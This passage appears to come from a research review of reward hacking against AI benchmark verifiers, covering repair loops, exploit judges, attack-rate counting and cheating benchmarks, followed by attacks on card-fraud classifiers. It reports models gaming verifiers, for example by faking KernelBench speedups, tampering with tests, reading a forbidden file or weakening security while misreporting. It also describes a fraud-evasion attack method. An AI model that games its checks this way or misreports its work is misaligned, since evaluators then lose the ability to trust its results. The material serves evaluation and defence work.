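The October loop begins by separating the agent from the verifier. Zeng and colleagues run the reference solution in a disposable environment and list the files it changes, which are the outputs the verifier needs. When an agent finishes, the system copies only the listed files into a fresh sandbox and grades them there. Houlamy and colleagues' SplitBench follows a similar principle, but the October loop uses the separation as a starting point for further attacks.

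The first list is deliberately broad and usually covers the agent's whole working directory, so files the agent has tampered with can still get through. In one task, where the agent has to fix a bug in the astronomy software library Astropy, the first list included test files that the agent could edit. The repair agent cut the list to the one source file that needed fixing and added its own tests. The attacker then found ways to interfere with those tests from within the source file, which led to several more repairs. After these repairs, Claude Opus 5, which could read the verifier, failed to exploit the task in three attempts.

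Separation is limited on KernelBench because the verifier must run the agent's program to time it. Zeng and colleagues therefore moved the timing to an external tool that the program can't easily alter. They also replaced the shared pool with shared notes, in which repair agents describe an exploit, the repair and any known harm to legitimate solutions. The system adds to each note whether the repair passed its checks, so agents working on other tasks can see which repairs broke legitimate solutions.

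Each repair must pass three checks before the loop accepts it. First, a language model reviews the change and blocks it if it weakens or hides tests or alters what counts as completing the task. The system then checks that every honest solution in a stored collection still passes. Finally, a solver attempts the task from scratch without seeing the verifier or the reference solution. If the solver succeeds, its solution can be added to the collection.

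In a task that asks for an image classifier, all 11 stored solutions passed after a repair, but the fresh solver failed because its honest program used a file that the repair had removed from the list of outputs. The repair agent put the file back on the list and kept its new protection against exploits. The faulty KernelBench repair in June had a similar cause, since the only solution used to check it never took the route that the repair had closed.

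Zeng and colleagues tested what each check contributed by removing the checks on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 5 made three honest attempts and three verifier-aware attacks on each task.

| Checks on each repair | Honest attempts that passed | Verifier-aware attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 91.2% | 63.1% |
| No review | 93.5% | 66.3% |
| No replay | 87.6% | 65.7% |
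| No fresh solver | 91.5% | 73.2% |
| None | 71.2% | 57.5% |

The checks are clearly necessary as a group, because without them the loop rejected many more honest solutions while blocking only slightly more attacks. The evidence for any one check is much weaker. Dropping the replay lost 11 honest passes out of 306, and dropping the fresh solver lost none, so the remaining checks seem to catch most of what a missing one would. Attacks succeeded more often without the fresh solver, but the reason is unclear and may just be variation between runs of the loop.

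### What the October repairs achieved

GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than any of the attackers used for measurement, ran the October loop on Terminal-Bench and on SETA, a large set of automatically generated command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra ran it on KernelBench. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 as shares of attempts, with three attempts per task in each condition. An attack counted only if it earned the required reward and GPT-5.6 Sol judged it an exploit.

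| Benchmark | Attempt | Original verifier | After separation | After the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench (102 tasks) | Blind attack | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| | Hinted attack | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| | Verifier-aware attack | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| | Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | Blind attack | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| | Hinted attack | 67.9% | 3.8% | 0% |
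| | Verifier-aware attack | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| | Honest attempt | 98.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
| SETA (155 tasks) | Blind attack | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| | Hinted attack | 98.7% | 39.1% | 15.9% |
| | Verifier-aware attack | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |
| | Honest attempt | 95.3% | 96.3% | 90.3% |

Separation alone removed most of the danger from eight known exploits on Terminal-Bench. The same exploits had mostly still worked after the June repairs, so the result supports the view that the shared environment had been the main obstacle to fixing them. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without separation, 82% of hinted attacks still succeeded at the end.

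Separation did very little against an attacker that could read the verifier. The repairs helped more, but most verifier-aware attacks still succeeded. On KernelBench, a blind Opus 5 never succeeded after the repairs, while a verifier-aware Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of attempts. Zhong and colleagues had measured their 0% on KernelBench only with blind attackers, and the October figures show that such a result can be a poor guide to how often an attacker with more information succeeds.

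The 37 blind attacks that still worked on Terminal-Bench (12.1% of attempts) were all on 18 of the 102 tasks. About two in three attempts on those 18 tasks succeeded. A developer could leave those tasks out of training, but that is less practical for verifier-aware attacks, which succeeded at least once on 73 tasks.

Zeng and colleagues chose Terminal-Bench tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit, so the starting rates don't describe the benchmark as a whole. The selection also helps explain why so few honest attempts failed. Other attackers' honest results were sometimes worse than Opus 5's. On SETA, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. The hinted results on KernelBench are less independent than the others. The paper's main text describes the hints as publicly documented exploits, but according to its appendix, the KernelBench hints came from the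 researchers' own preliminary runs of the loop.

One KernelBench task shows how the loop can stop too early. The agent had to speed up the calculation of an average. After five repairs, the attacker failed three times in a row, and the loop labelled the task robust. Opus 5 then exploited the task by running the calculation on the computer's ordinary processor, where the timing tool didn't count it.

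### One repair or many rounds

The loop is worth running only if repeated attacks find more than a single thorough attack would. To test this, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated Terminal-Bench task, from at most 45 attempts, and gave them all to the repair agent for a single repair. They did this with and without the checks that protect honest work. The table shows the results for Opus 5.

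| Method | Honest attempts | Blind attacks | Hinted attacks | Verifier-aware attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One repair, with checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 8.8% | 72.5% |
| Two rounds of the loop | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| Fifteen rounds of the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The paper's text compares 63.1% for the full loop with 72.5% for one repair. The 72.5% figure comes from the version without checks, which rejected many more honest solutions. With the checks in place for both, the gap is 20 percentage points, so this comparison understates the full loop's advantage. The loop did lose slightly more honest attempts than the checked single repair.

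The full loop used an estimated $153 of model time for 105 tasks, compared with $25 for the single repair, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loop's advantage may come from the extra computation. The results after two rounds suggest that not all of it does. Two rounds allow at most six attack attempts per task, far fewer than 45, and the loop was already ahead of the checked single repair against every kind of attack. In the Astropy task, the single repair added new tests but left in place a comparison function that the agent could replace. The loop's attacker exploited that function as soon as the new tests depended on it, so an attack collected before the repair couldn't have revealed the problem. Later repairs in the loop removed the function.

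People can also repeat the cycle themselves. For Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a set of hard tasks from many benchmarks, a judge model examined ordinary runs for both undeserved passes and undeserved failures. Human reviewers repaired the tasks, and frontier models ran them again. Reviewers dropped the tasks they couldn't fix, which reduced the set from 100 to 82. The judge flagged only 9 of 1,414 runs on the final set as exploits. That rate can't be compared with the attack success rates above, because nobody had told these agents to cheat. The reviewers also corrected verifiers that had been unfair from the start, such as one that compared spreadsheets with outdated values. The automatic loop has no step for this, though its checks can stop a repair from making a verifier less fair, and before the first round it drops tasks whose verifier rejects every solution.

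### Weaker models defending against stronger ones

Both papers claim that repairs by a weaker model can protect a verifier against stronger attackers. If so, developers could use current models to prepare tests for more capable future ones. The models differed substantially in ability. Terminal-Bench reports that GPT-5.6 Luna passes 14.3% of the tasks in version 3.0 of its benchmark, a newer and harder set, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the October attackers, passes 34.4%.

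The evidence supports the claim well for blind attackers. Luna's repairs to the separated Terminal-Bench tasks lowered the attack success rate from 19.9% to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 30.1% to 12.1% for Opus 5 and from 19.9% to 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate fell by about 60% for all three models, which come from different companies, so the repairs weren't specific to attackers similar to Luna.

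However, Luna could read the verifier, and these attackers couldn't. When Zeng and colleagues removed that access from the attacker in the loop, the repairs achieved little beyond separation. Blind attacks by Opus 5 then succeeded in 25.8% of attempts, and verifier-aware attacks in 91.2%. When the stronger models had the same access as Luna, they still succeeded in 40% to 63% of attempts after the full set of repairs. The experiments therefore support only the narrower claim that a weaker model can protect a verifier against a stronger one that knows less about it.

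Whether that is enough depends on what the target system can know. Zhong and colleagues expect an agent in training or evaluation to see only the task, which makes the blind attacker the realistic one. But a model might already know the grading code, as Houlamy and colleagues assume. Both groups have published their hardened verifiers or plan to, which helps other researchers but could give later models some of the knowledge that the blind attackers lacked.

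More computation helps a weaker defender, but the gains shrink. The success rate of Opus 5's verifier-aware attacks fell by 19 percentage points in the first two rounds and by only 4 in the last five. For blind attacks, the rate was 13.1% after five rounds and 12.1% after fifteen. Luna may have run out of exploits it could find, in which case extra rounds with the same model wouldn't help.

Zhong and colleagues offer a reason not to worry too much about exploits the attacker misses. An attacker and a target system from the same generation of models have learned from similar data, so they will probably overlook similar things. This is a good argument for rerunning the loop whenever a new model appears. It doesn't help with the more ambitious goal of preparing for future models, which are the most likely to find what today's attackers overlook. Zeng and colleagues suggest running the loop alongside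 reinforcement learning so that the repairs keep pace with the model in training, but they leave for future work whether this would reduce reward hacking.

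## How a discovered exploit is scored

Zhong and colleagues used an attacker to harden KernelBench, a benchmark for writing faster graphics-processor programs. The verifier divides the reference program's running time by the submitted program's. The attacker slowed down the reference program, which made its own program look 93,862 times as fast as the reference.

An exploit like this is scored on several separate questions. The score was clearly high, and it was undeserved because the gain came from sabotaging the comparison. All 100 KernelBench tasks in the experiment use the same verifier, so the method would probably work on many of them. The effect is severe because the false speedup has no upper limit. The exploit also seems to have been new, since blind attackers never found it in 49 attempts on the same task.

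When a score isn't pass or fail, testers need a threshold for what counts as "high". Zhong and colleagues counted a KernelBench attack as successful only if it reached a speedup of at least 12. They had considered 10, but a few programs with speedups between 10 and 12 were faster because they calculated with less precise numbers, which is arguably legitimate. Zeng and colleagues later used 10 and also required a judge to confirm the exploit.

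### Ways to decide that a score was undeserved

Researchers have used several kinds of reference judgement, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Reference judgement | How it settles the question | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated ground truth | Researchers define one model's scores as correct | Holds only inside the artificial setup |
| Planted exploit | Software records whether the agent used a loophole that researchers put there | Misses every other exploit |
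| Impossible task | No honest solution can pass, so a pass indicates cheating | An agent may try to repair the contradiction openly |
| Hidden tests | A program that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones is suspect | Honest mistakes fail too |
| Human review | People read the record of the run | Slow, so samples are small |
| Model judge | A language model reads the record | Error rates vary with the judge and the type of run |

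*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants two loopholes, a hidden solution and readable tests, in the 89 tasks of a revised Terminal-Bench. Software records whether the agent uses either loophole, so nobody has to interpret the agent's intentions. This check would miss an agent that exploited only a different loophole.

ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, gives agents programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that an agent may take the contradiction for a mistake, fix it and report what it did. The agent would then pass the tests, but few people would call that cheating.

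Humans and model judges can weigh such circumstances, but they have to decide what counts as cheating. In one task from Zhong and colleagues' audit of command-line benchmarks, an agent had to rewrite a script to run in a simpler command interpreter. Instead, it added a few lines that hand the script back to the original interpreter. The script produces the right output, and some engineers might accept that as a practical fix. Zeng and colleagues list it as a failure of the verifier because the agent never did the rewrite.

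Borderline cases like this are common. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which describes the dataset of 3,632 exploit runs from the audit, labels 849 of them as meeting the letter of the instructions while violating their intent, and 339 as using a trivially simple method that happens to pass. A stricter or more lenient judge could change whether many of these runs count as exploits, even if the verifiers stayed the same.

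### What the judge changed in the audit

In the audit, a model judge classed 75% of the 4,848 passing runs as exploits, but the share varied widely between the three attackers. The counts below come from the final stage, which covered tasks already known to be exploitable.

| Attacker | Attempts | Exploits | Honest solutions | Failed attempts | Exploits as a share of passing runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
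| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,462 | 1,119 | 1,027 | 316 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,163 | 1,495 | 38 | 630 | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,664 | 1,018 | 151 | 495 | 87% |

After the reference judge removes honest solutions, Gemini is the most successful attacker, at 69%, and Opus the least, at 45%. A tester who counted every pass would instead conclude that Opus was the most dangerous, because it passed 87% of the time, compared with about 70% for the other two.

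The table also shows that an attack success rate depends partly on the attacker's willingness to attack. The researchers told all three models to pass without doing the task, yet Opus did the task in nearly half of its passing runs. It may have been reluctant to cheat, or good enough at the tasks that doing them was easier than cheating. Either way, a test that used only Opus would have made these verifiers look harder to game than they are.

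People checked the judge's verdicts in 49 environments and found no false alarms. In a random sample, that result would still allow a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, and the uncertainty is larger here because these were simply the first 49 environments. When a run was too long for the judge, it read only the beginning, so it could have missed an exploit near the end. Any exploits it missed would be among the 1,216 runs it cleared, 84% of which Opus produced.

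### How reliably models recognise exploits

Evidence from short programming tasks is encouraging. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems from LiveCodeBench in an environment where they could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into their programs or editing the test files. It compared three ways of catching this with human review: hidden tests, a model judge and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little.

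It makes sense that hidden tests did poorly, because a program with hard-coded answers fails them, but so does a genuine attempt with a bug. Somebody still has to read the code to tell the two apart. The qualification "unambiguous" matters, though, because a judge is most useful where people would be unsure.

TRACE, a dataset published by Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian in January 2026, is a harder test. It contains human-reviewed records of agents using tools over many steps, sorted into 54 kinds of exploit. Judges did better when they saw several runs side by side than when they saw one alone, presumably because an exploit stands out next to ordinary attempts. Wang and colleagues at Berkeley still cite TRACE as evidence that detection is far from reliable even under such controlled conditions.

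In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) help explain why EvilGenie and TRACE support different conclusions. They gave six models, including cheap ones such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5 Nano, the same judging instructions and 5,021 responses from six datasets. The best judges were right about 93% of the time overall. The four strongest judges with full results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and MALT, a similar dataset of long agent runs from METR, than on the other datasets. Most of this drop came from missed exploits, with the share these judges caught falling by 25 to 28 points.

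Long runs give a judge more chances to overlook something. But the datasets also differ in their tasks, formats and kinds of exploit, and Quan and colleagues don't claim to know which difference is responsible.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of exploit. The same four judges were right in 98% to 100% of cases when judging whether an agent had rewritten the code that computes its reward, but in only 54% to 72% when judging whether it had manipulated the surrounding software, such as the program that runs the tests. The second category had at most 43 examples, so its figures are rough. They are still worrying for agent benchmarks, where many of the most powerful exploits are of this type.

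The choice of judge can matter more than any of this. At the same cut-off, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2% of honest responses and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35%. Changing what the judge reads has unpredictable effects. Removing the recorded reasoning from the responses raised one Qwen judge's AUC from 0.78 to 0.85 but lowered another's from 0.98 to 0.95.

#### When the attacker doesn't explain itself

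Attackers in an audit often write openly about the shortcut they are looking for, which makes judging easy. To measure how much this helps, Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate each exploit run three times: as recorded, with the reasoning rewritten to remove any mention of cheating, and with all the attacker's comments deleted. Each time, they set the cut-off so that the judge wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs.

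| What the judge could read | AUC | Exploits caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions and original reasoning | 0.97 | 82% |
| Actions and rewritten reasoning | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions only | 0.92 | 44% |

The share of exploits caught drops by almost half, though AUC falls only slightly. The first row probably overstates the judge's performance, because the labels that define an exploit came largely from another model judge. The AUC of 0.97 therefore partly measures how well the two judges agree.

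How often a judge's alarms are correct depends on how common exploits are. In the audit, three quarters of passing runs were exploits, so a judge with the error rates in the first row would be right in about 98% of its alarms. Suppose instead that a developer uses the same judge on 10,000 runs from an ordinary evaluation, of which 100 are exploits. It would catch 82 of them but also flag 495 of the 9,900 honest runs, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct. A judge that works well for confirming attacks can therefore be of little use for finding rare cheating unless people review the runs it flags.

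A judge's overall accuracy can hide its false positives when most of the runs it is tested on involve cheating. Harbor, a framework for running agent evaluations, hosts a set of 1,000 labelled Terminal-Bench runs for testing judges, and only 154 are clean. A judge that called every run cheating would be right about 85% of the time.

### Rates per trial and per task

Once a judge has confirmed the exploits, there are two common ways to count them. The per-trial rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed. The per-task rate is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. Both are called "attack success rate", but their values can differ greatly.

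If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the per-task rate after k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)^k

After the October repairs to Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5 made three blind attacks on each task, and 12.1% of the attacks succeeded. If each attack had an independent 12.1% chance of success, we would expect 32% of tasks (1 − 0.879³) to be exploited at least once, but the actual figure was 17.6%.

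The successful attacks clustered on certain tasks. The 37 successes could have been spread over anywhere from 13 to 37 tasks, and they fell on 18. The same pattern appears in other results by Zeng and colleagues for Opus 5.

| Attack | Per-trial rate | Per-task rate if attempts were independent | Actual per-task rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench, blind, before repair | 69.9% | 97% | 87.3% |
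| Terminal-Bench, blind, after repair | 12.1% | 32% | 17.6% |
| Terminal-Bench, verifier-aware, after repair | 63.1% | 95% | 71.6% |
| SETA, blind, after repair | 35.1% | 73% | 50.3% |
| SETA, verifier-aware, after repair | 74.2% | 98% | 86.5% |

Which rate matters depends on how the tasks are used. If a leaderboard runs each task once, the per-trial rate predicts how many undeserved passes an agent would get if it behaved like the attacker. The per-task rate is the better warning in reinforcement learning, where a model may attempt the same task many times and training reinforces whatever succeeds. Finding an exploit once, even by luck, can be enough for the model to start learning it.

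A per-task rate means little without the number of attempts, since it can only rise as attempts are added. Across Terminal-Bench, KernelBench and SETA, a blind Opus 5 could originally exploit 295 tasks. After the repairs, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. That is progress, but it doesn't show that all 201 are secure, because an exploit that works one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time.

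### Why the figures for Terminal-Bench disagree

Published estimates of the share of Terminal-Bench tasks that can be exploited range from 15% to 100%. They are based on different tasks, attackers and counting rules.

| Measurement | Tasks | Attacker | Tasks exploited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit, as reported in June 2026 | 89 (version 2.0) | Three blind models | 15% |
| Audit, as reported in October 2026 | The same 89 | The same three blind models | 53% |
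| June repair experiment, before repair | 77 from versions 1.0 and 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind, three attempts | 56%, counting any pass |
| October repair experiment, before repair | 102 that a weaker model could solve and exploit | Claude Opus 5, verifier-aware, three attempts | 100% |
| BenchJack | 241 | A coding agent that reads the grading code and refines one exploit | 100% |

BenchJack reached 100% because it looked for a weakness that the tasks share. The exploits in the audit are specific to individual tasks, according to Bercovich and colleagues, so the audit's attackers had to find each one separately, without seeing how the grading worked. The October experiment also reached 100%, partly because of how the researchers had selected its tasks.

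#### 15% or 53%

Zhong and colleagues in June counted 13 of 89 tasks as exploitable (15%), and Zeng and colleagues in October counted 47 (53%). A difference in attackers can't explain the gap, because both groups name the same three models and the same blind conditions, and both report 3,632 exploits among 4,848 passing runs. Across the whole audit, the number of exploitable tasks rose from 323 to 409. All 86 added tasks belong to the Terminal-Bench family of benchmarks, and the number from SETA stayed at 238. Zeng and colleagues give no reason for the change in their account of the audit.

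According to the description of the dataset from April, Bercovich and colleagues first ran over 40,000 attacks on 1,860 tasks and found at least one exploit in 395 of them. They attacked those 395 again and confirmed 331. The 3,632 exploit runs all come from this second stage, so they can't cover 409 different tasks.

Double counting can't explain the 47 exploitable tasks among the 89, although it could inflate the total, since 88 of those 89 tasks also appear in the original Terminal-Bench. The dataset lists 14 exploitable tasks from version 2.0 and 36 from the original. At least eight of these are duplicates, so there are at most 42 distinct tasks, even if all of them belong to the 89. The October count must therefore include exploits from outside the published runs or contain a mistake. Most likely, the researchers attacked the Terminal-Bench tasks further, or judged earlier runs more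 leniently, and updated the number of tasks but not the number of runs.

The 15% figure may be too low. The audit had found exploits in 28 (36%) of the 77 tasks that Zhong and colleagues later used for repairs. When they attacked the unrepaired tasks again with just one of the audit's three models, it passed 56% of them within three attempts. Some of those passes were honest solutions, but a judge classed only 10% of passing attacks across the experiment as honest. The first audit therefore probably missed a fair number of exploitable tasks, which makes a figure well above 15% plausible but doesn't confirm 53%.

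The rate for the whole audit is uncertain for the same reason. The June figure of 16% is 323 different tasks divided by 1,968, a total that counts shared tasks more than once. Dividing by the 1,860 different tasks gives 17%, compared with 22% in October.

### Severity and novelty

Counting exploited tasks gives every exploit the same weight. In 80 of the runs in Terminal Wrench, the agent weakened a system's security while reporting that it had followed the instructions. Each such exploit invalidates one benchmark score, just as faking a screen size would, but a model that learned in training to weaken security and misreport it could do far more harm than one that learned to fake a screen size.

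Researchers have only rough measures of severity. Zeng and colleagues' audit judge had a separate label for "serious" exploits, such as copying leaked answers, tampering with tests, faking measurements or submitting a program with no real content. The label separates clear bypasses from minor shortcuts but does not measure consequences outside the benchmark. The size of the false score is another measure, but it works only where scores have no fixed maximum, as on KernelBench.

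Novelty is harder to measure. The 3,632 exploit runs are not 3,632 different exploits. Bercovich and colleagues sorted them into 11 overlapping categories, and 62% fell into the largest, which covers programs that pass the tests but contain no real logic. Categories this broad can't show whether one repair would stop two exploits with the same label. A more practical test is to block the known exploit and see whether the new one still works. A repair loop does this each time it attacks again.

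Checking only known exploits can be misleading. After the October repairs to Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 succeeded less than half as often when given descriptions of known exploits as when it had to think of its own. The descriptions distracted the attacker by directing it to weaknesses that the repairs had mostly removed.

### Exploitable metrics and systems that cheat

An attack success rate measures how often a model succeeds at cheating when told to cheat. How often a model would cheat unprompted is a property of the target system and needs a different test. Most models may ignore a verifier's flaws even when they are easy to exploit, or a model may constantly try to cheat a verifier that it can't exploit.

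Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests 13 models on multi-step tasks that offer natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

Using CheatBench, Phan and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, found much higher rates of cheating in newer models. Each of the benchmark's agent tasks sets an expectation of honest work, includes a clue that leads to an opportunity to cheat, and defines in advance which action counts as cheating. In one task, an agent has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken. The image's metadata names a file containing the coordinates. The agent is allowed to notice the filename, but trying to read the file counts as cheating.

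CheatBench counts an attempt to cheat even if it fails, so it can record cheating when no metric has been gamed. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment of its abilities. After seven rejected designs, it wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, but it opened the file in its next action.

Overall scores for nine agents ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Each score averages ten categories, which are not all measured the same way. Most measure the share of runs in which the agent tried to cheat, but software engineering counts tasks with at least one attempt, and sycophancy measures how far a model's estimates shift towards the user's opinion. Averaging also hides large differences between categories. GPT-6 Astra scored 47% overall, but it cheated in every run of the tedious computation tasks and never in software engineering.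 More than half of Opus 5.5's total comes from mathematical research, where it cheated in 62% of runs.

The rates also depend heavily on the setup. When Phan and colleagues replaced the developer's own agent software with a general-purpose alternative, Muse Spark 1.3's average rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. In a chess task, changing one sentence so that the goal was to show ability against other players, rather than to beat the best chess programs, sharply reduced cheating. Reminders not to cheat often helped, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after being told to submit its own work.

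Phan and colleagues leave most rules unstated, because stating a ban would test obedience and hint to the agent that someone is checking. The drawback is that some verdicts depend on what a reasonable agent should have understood. They also warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

In late 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes 25 reward-hacking scenarios. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, gives rates for three models that CheatBench also covers.

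| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan's tracker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Opus 5.5 has a far lower cheating rate than the other two models on both tests, which is decent evidence that the models really differ. The tests rank the other two in opposite orders, and every rate is lower in the tracker. The tracker's lowest rate, 0.8%, belongs to GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model that scored 47% on CheatBench. Better training and the choice of scenarios may each explain part of that gap, and separating their effects would require running both versions on the same test.

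## Results in fraud detection and network monitoring

Banks, insurers and tax authorities dealt with people gaming their metrics long before AI developers did. When someone pays by card, the bank can't see whether the payment is honest, so its software calculates a risk score and blocks payments that score too high. An exploit is a fraud that the software accepts as genuine. Testing such a score is much like testing a reward model, except that the attacker stands in for a criminal instead of for another AI system. A real fraud also has to earn the criminal money, which most published tests don't measure.

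### What a fraudster can change and see

Most research on fooling classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories, such as genuine and fraudulent) uses images, where the attacker can usually change any pixel and try as many images as it likes. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, explain why fooling a card-fraud classifier is harder. Every attempt needs a stolen or cloned card, which costs money, and the bank may block the card. The classifier also uses the past activity of the card and the payment terminal. A €200 payment might be normal for one card and suspicious for another, and a fraudster who has just obtained the card usually doesn't know which.

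Fraudsters get poor feedback as well. Even if the bank accepts a payment, an investigator may review it later and block the card, so the fraudster can't be sure the attempt worked. Banks also keep updating their classifiers as customers' habits change, so a working method may fail a month later.

Fraudsters do have one advantage in that their payments only have to get past the software, because investigators see only the few payments it rates most suspicious. An altered image usually has to look normal to a person as well.

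Testers who ignore these conditions will misjudge the threat, and Lunghi and colleagues point out that errors in either direction are harmful. A skilled fraudster can get through if a bank underestimates the threat. A bank that overestimates it may give up accuracy for robustness, and then block more honest payments or miss more ordinary frauds.

### Learning to pass a payment check

FRAUD-RLA, published in February 2025, is an attacker designed for these conditions. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, describe a payment as three groups of features:

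x = (x_c, x_k, x_u)

The attacker controls the features x_c, which include the amount. It knows but can't change x_k, such as the card's brand, and it neither knows nor controls x_u, such as the card's payment history. The attacker may also know in general how the bank's system works, but not the parameters of the trained classifier. Earlier attacks on banking systems relied on a much stronger assumption, that the fraudster had infected the victim's device and could read past payments.

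For each attempt, the attacker sees x_k, chooses x_c and submits the payment. Its reward is 1 if the system accepts the payment and 0 if the system blocks it. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the attacker on these rewards. There is no separate practice phase and the success rate counts every attempt, so the attacker has to balance trying new choices of x_c against repeating those that already work.

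Lunghi and colleagues tested FRAUD-RLA on simulated card payments, on about 250,000 real European payments from September 2013, and on artificial clusters of points unrelated to payments. They attacked two classifiers, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and a neural network, each paired with a simple rule that rejects extreme values.

The baseline for comparison was mimicry, which picks values at random from a statistical model of genuine payments. The comparison favours mimicry because it uses a sample of genuine payments, which FRAUD-RLA doesn't need. The table shows the share of attempts that passed, for the best version of mimicry in each case and for FRAUD-RLA averaged over its first 4,000 attempts.

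| Data | Features outside the attacker's control | Forest, mimicry | Forest, FRAUD-RLA | Neural network, mimicry | Neural network, FRAUD-RLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated | None | 86% | 75% | 90% | 89% |
| Simulated | Terminal's history | 57% | 53% | 60% | 91% |
| Simulated | Customer's history | 66% | 74% | 75% | 92% |
| Simulated | Both histories | 26% | 28% | 33% | 97% |
| Real | None | 99% | 91% | 94% | 93% |
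| Real | Half, all unknown | 71% | 89% | 41% | 95% |
| Real | Three quarters, most of them unknown | 34% | 64% | 26% | 96% |

Lunghi and colleagues say that a typical fraudster knows neither history. Without either history, FRAUD-RLA got past the neural network almost every time on the simulated data, but it got past the forest only 28% of the time, hardly more often than mimicry did. The paper's claim that the attack works even under severe limits is therefore well supported for neural networks, but for forests the support comes mainly from the results on real payments.

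Mimicry did better than FRAUD-RLA in several cases where the attacker controlled everything, so the paper's conclusion that FRAUD-RLA consistently beats the baselines isn't quite right. On one set of artificial points, Mimicry got past the forest every time, while FRAUD-RLA did so 53% of the time. Lunghi and colleagues consider full control very unlikely in practice, so these results matter less than the size of the gap suggests.

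The most useful result for a bank is probably that the two classifiers performed very differently under attack. On ordinary simulated frauds, the forest caught 82% and the neural network 81%, so a bank would have had no reason to prefer either based on a conventional accuracy test.

FRAUD-RLA's success against the neural network rose as it controlled fewer features. An attacker with fewer values to choose has less to learn and fewer ways to trigger the rule against extreme values. The increase also means that the neural network's decision depended heavily on the few features the attacker could still change. Lunghi and colleagues are now trying to build classifiers that rely mainly on features a fraudster can't control or see.

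### What the successful attempts would cost

In FRAUD-RLA's formulation, blocking a payment also blocks the card, so the success rates give a rough count of lost cards. Against the forest on simulated data, with the attacker in full control, FRAUD-RLA passed 15% of its first 300 attempts, 37% of its first 1,000 and 75% of all 4,000. It therefore lost 255 cards in the first 300 attempts and 1,000 in total. About 88% of the last 3,000 attempts passed. When both histories were hidden, it lost 2,880 cards to the forest but only about 120 to the neural network.

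Whether those losses are worth it depends on how much each accepted payment brings in, but the reward doesn't account for that. An accepted payment earns the attacker 1 point whether it is worth €2 or €2,000. An attacker that gets 97% of its payments accepted at €2 each makes €1.94 per attempt, while one that gets 28% accepted at €100 each makes €28. FRAUD-RLA would rate the first attacker as far more successful. Multiplying the reward by the payment amount would fix this, and might well change which kinds of payment the attacker learns to make.

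The test is also easier than committing real fraud because the attacker learns at once whether each payment passed, and the classifier stays the same for all 4,000 attempts. Lunghi and colleagues list delayed feedback among the features still to add, along with limits on how often a fraudster can pay without raising an alarm. They say FRAUD-RLA isn't an immediate threat to any real system.

Other choices make it hard to tell how a bank's own system would do. Lunghi and colleagues balanced the data so that frauds were as common as genuine payments. They argue that this doesn't directly affect the attack, and FRAUD-RLA indeed never trains on the data, but the balancing does affect the classifier. Judging by its figures on simulated data, the forest wrongly flags about 4% of genuine payments. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every fraud it caught.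 A bank would have to make the classifier less sensitive, and more frauds would get through even without an attacker.

According to the paper, the rule against extreme values rejects a payment if any feature falls among the most extreme 10% of values. With 30 independent features, as many as the real dataset has, such a rule would reject about 96% of honest payments. The rule in the experiments must have been milder, since FRAUD-RLA got 96% of its payments past the neural network when it could not control most features. The paper gives the classifiers' accuracy, but not how often the classifier and the rule together would reject honest payments.

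### Whether a generated fraud is still a fraud

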